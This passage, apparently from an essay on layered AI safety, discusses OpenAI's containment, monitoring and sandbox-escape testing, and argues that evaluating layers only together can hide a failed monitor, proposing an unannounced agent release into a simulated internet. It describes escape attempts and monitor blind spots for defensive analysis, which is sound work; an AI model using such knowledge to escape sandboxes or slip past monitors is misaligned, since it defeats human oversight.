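The proposal also recommends storing transcripts where nobody can alter them. It covers only this kind of training, not the use of finished models.

Each pillar is therefore worked on separately, and containment is also tested against an opponent that adapts. None of the recommendations in the Indian Express account is to disable one pillar and measure whether the other two suffice. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a later OpenAI post, describes a fourth layer of protection, safeguards that block actions. OpenAI says it evaluates both models and safeguards, and asks at each stage whether the combined protections are sufficient. It also continuously has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sandboxes.

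Evaluating the layers only in combination can hide one that has stopped working. If the sandbox blocks every escape attempt, the monitor may have no successful escape to detect, so it could be broken, like the shuttle's unplugged brake cable, without the evaluation showing it. To test the monitor, OpenAI could release an agent into a simulated internet without warning the staff on duty, then measure how long they take to stop the run.
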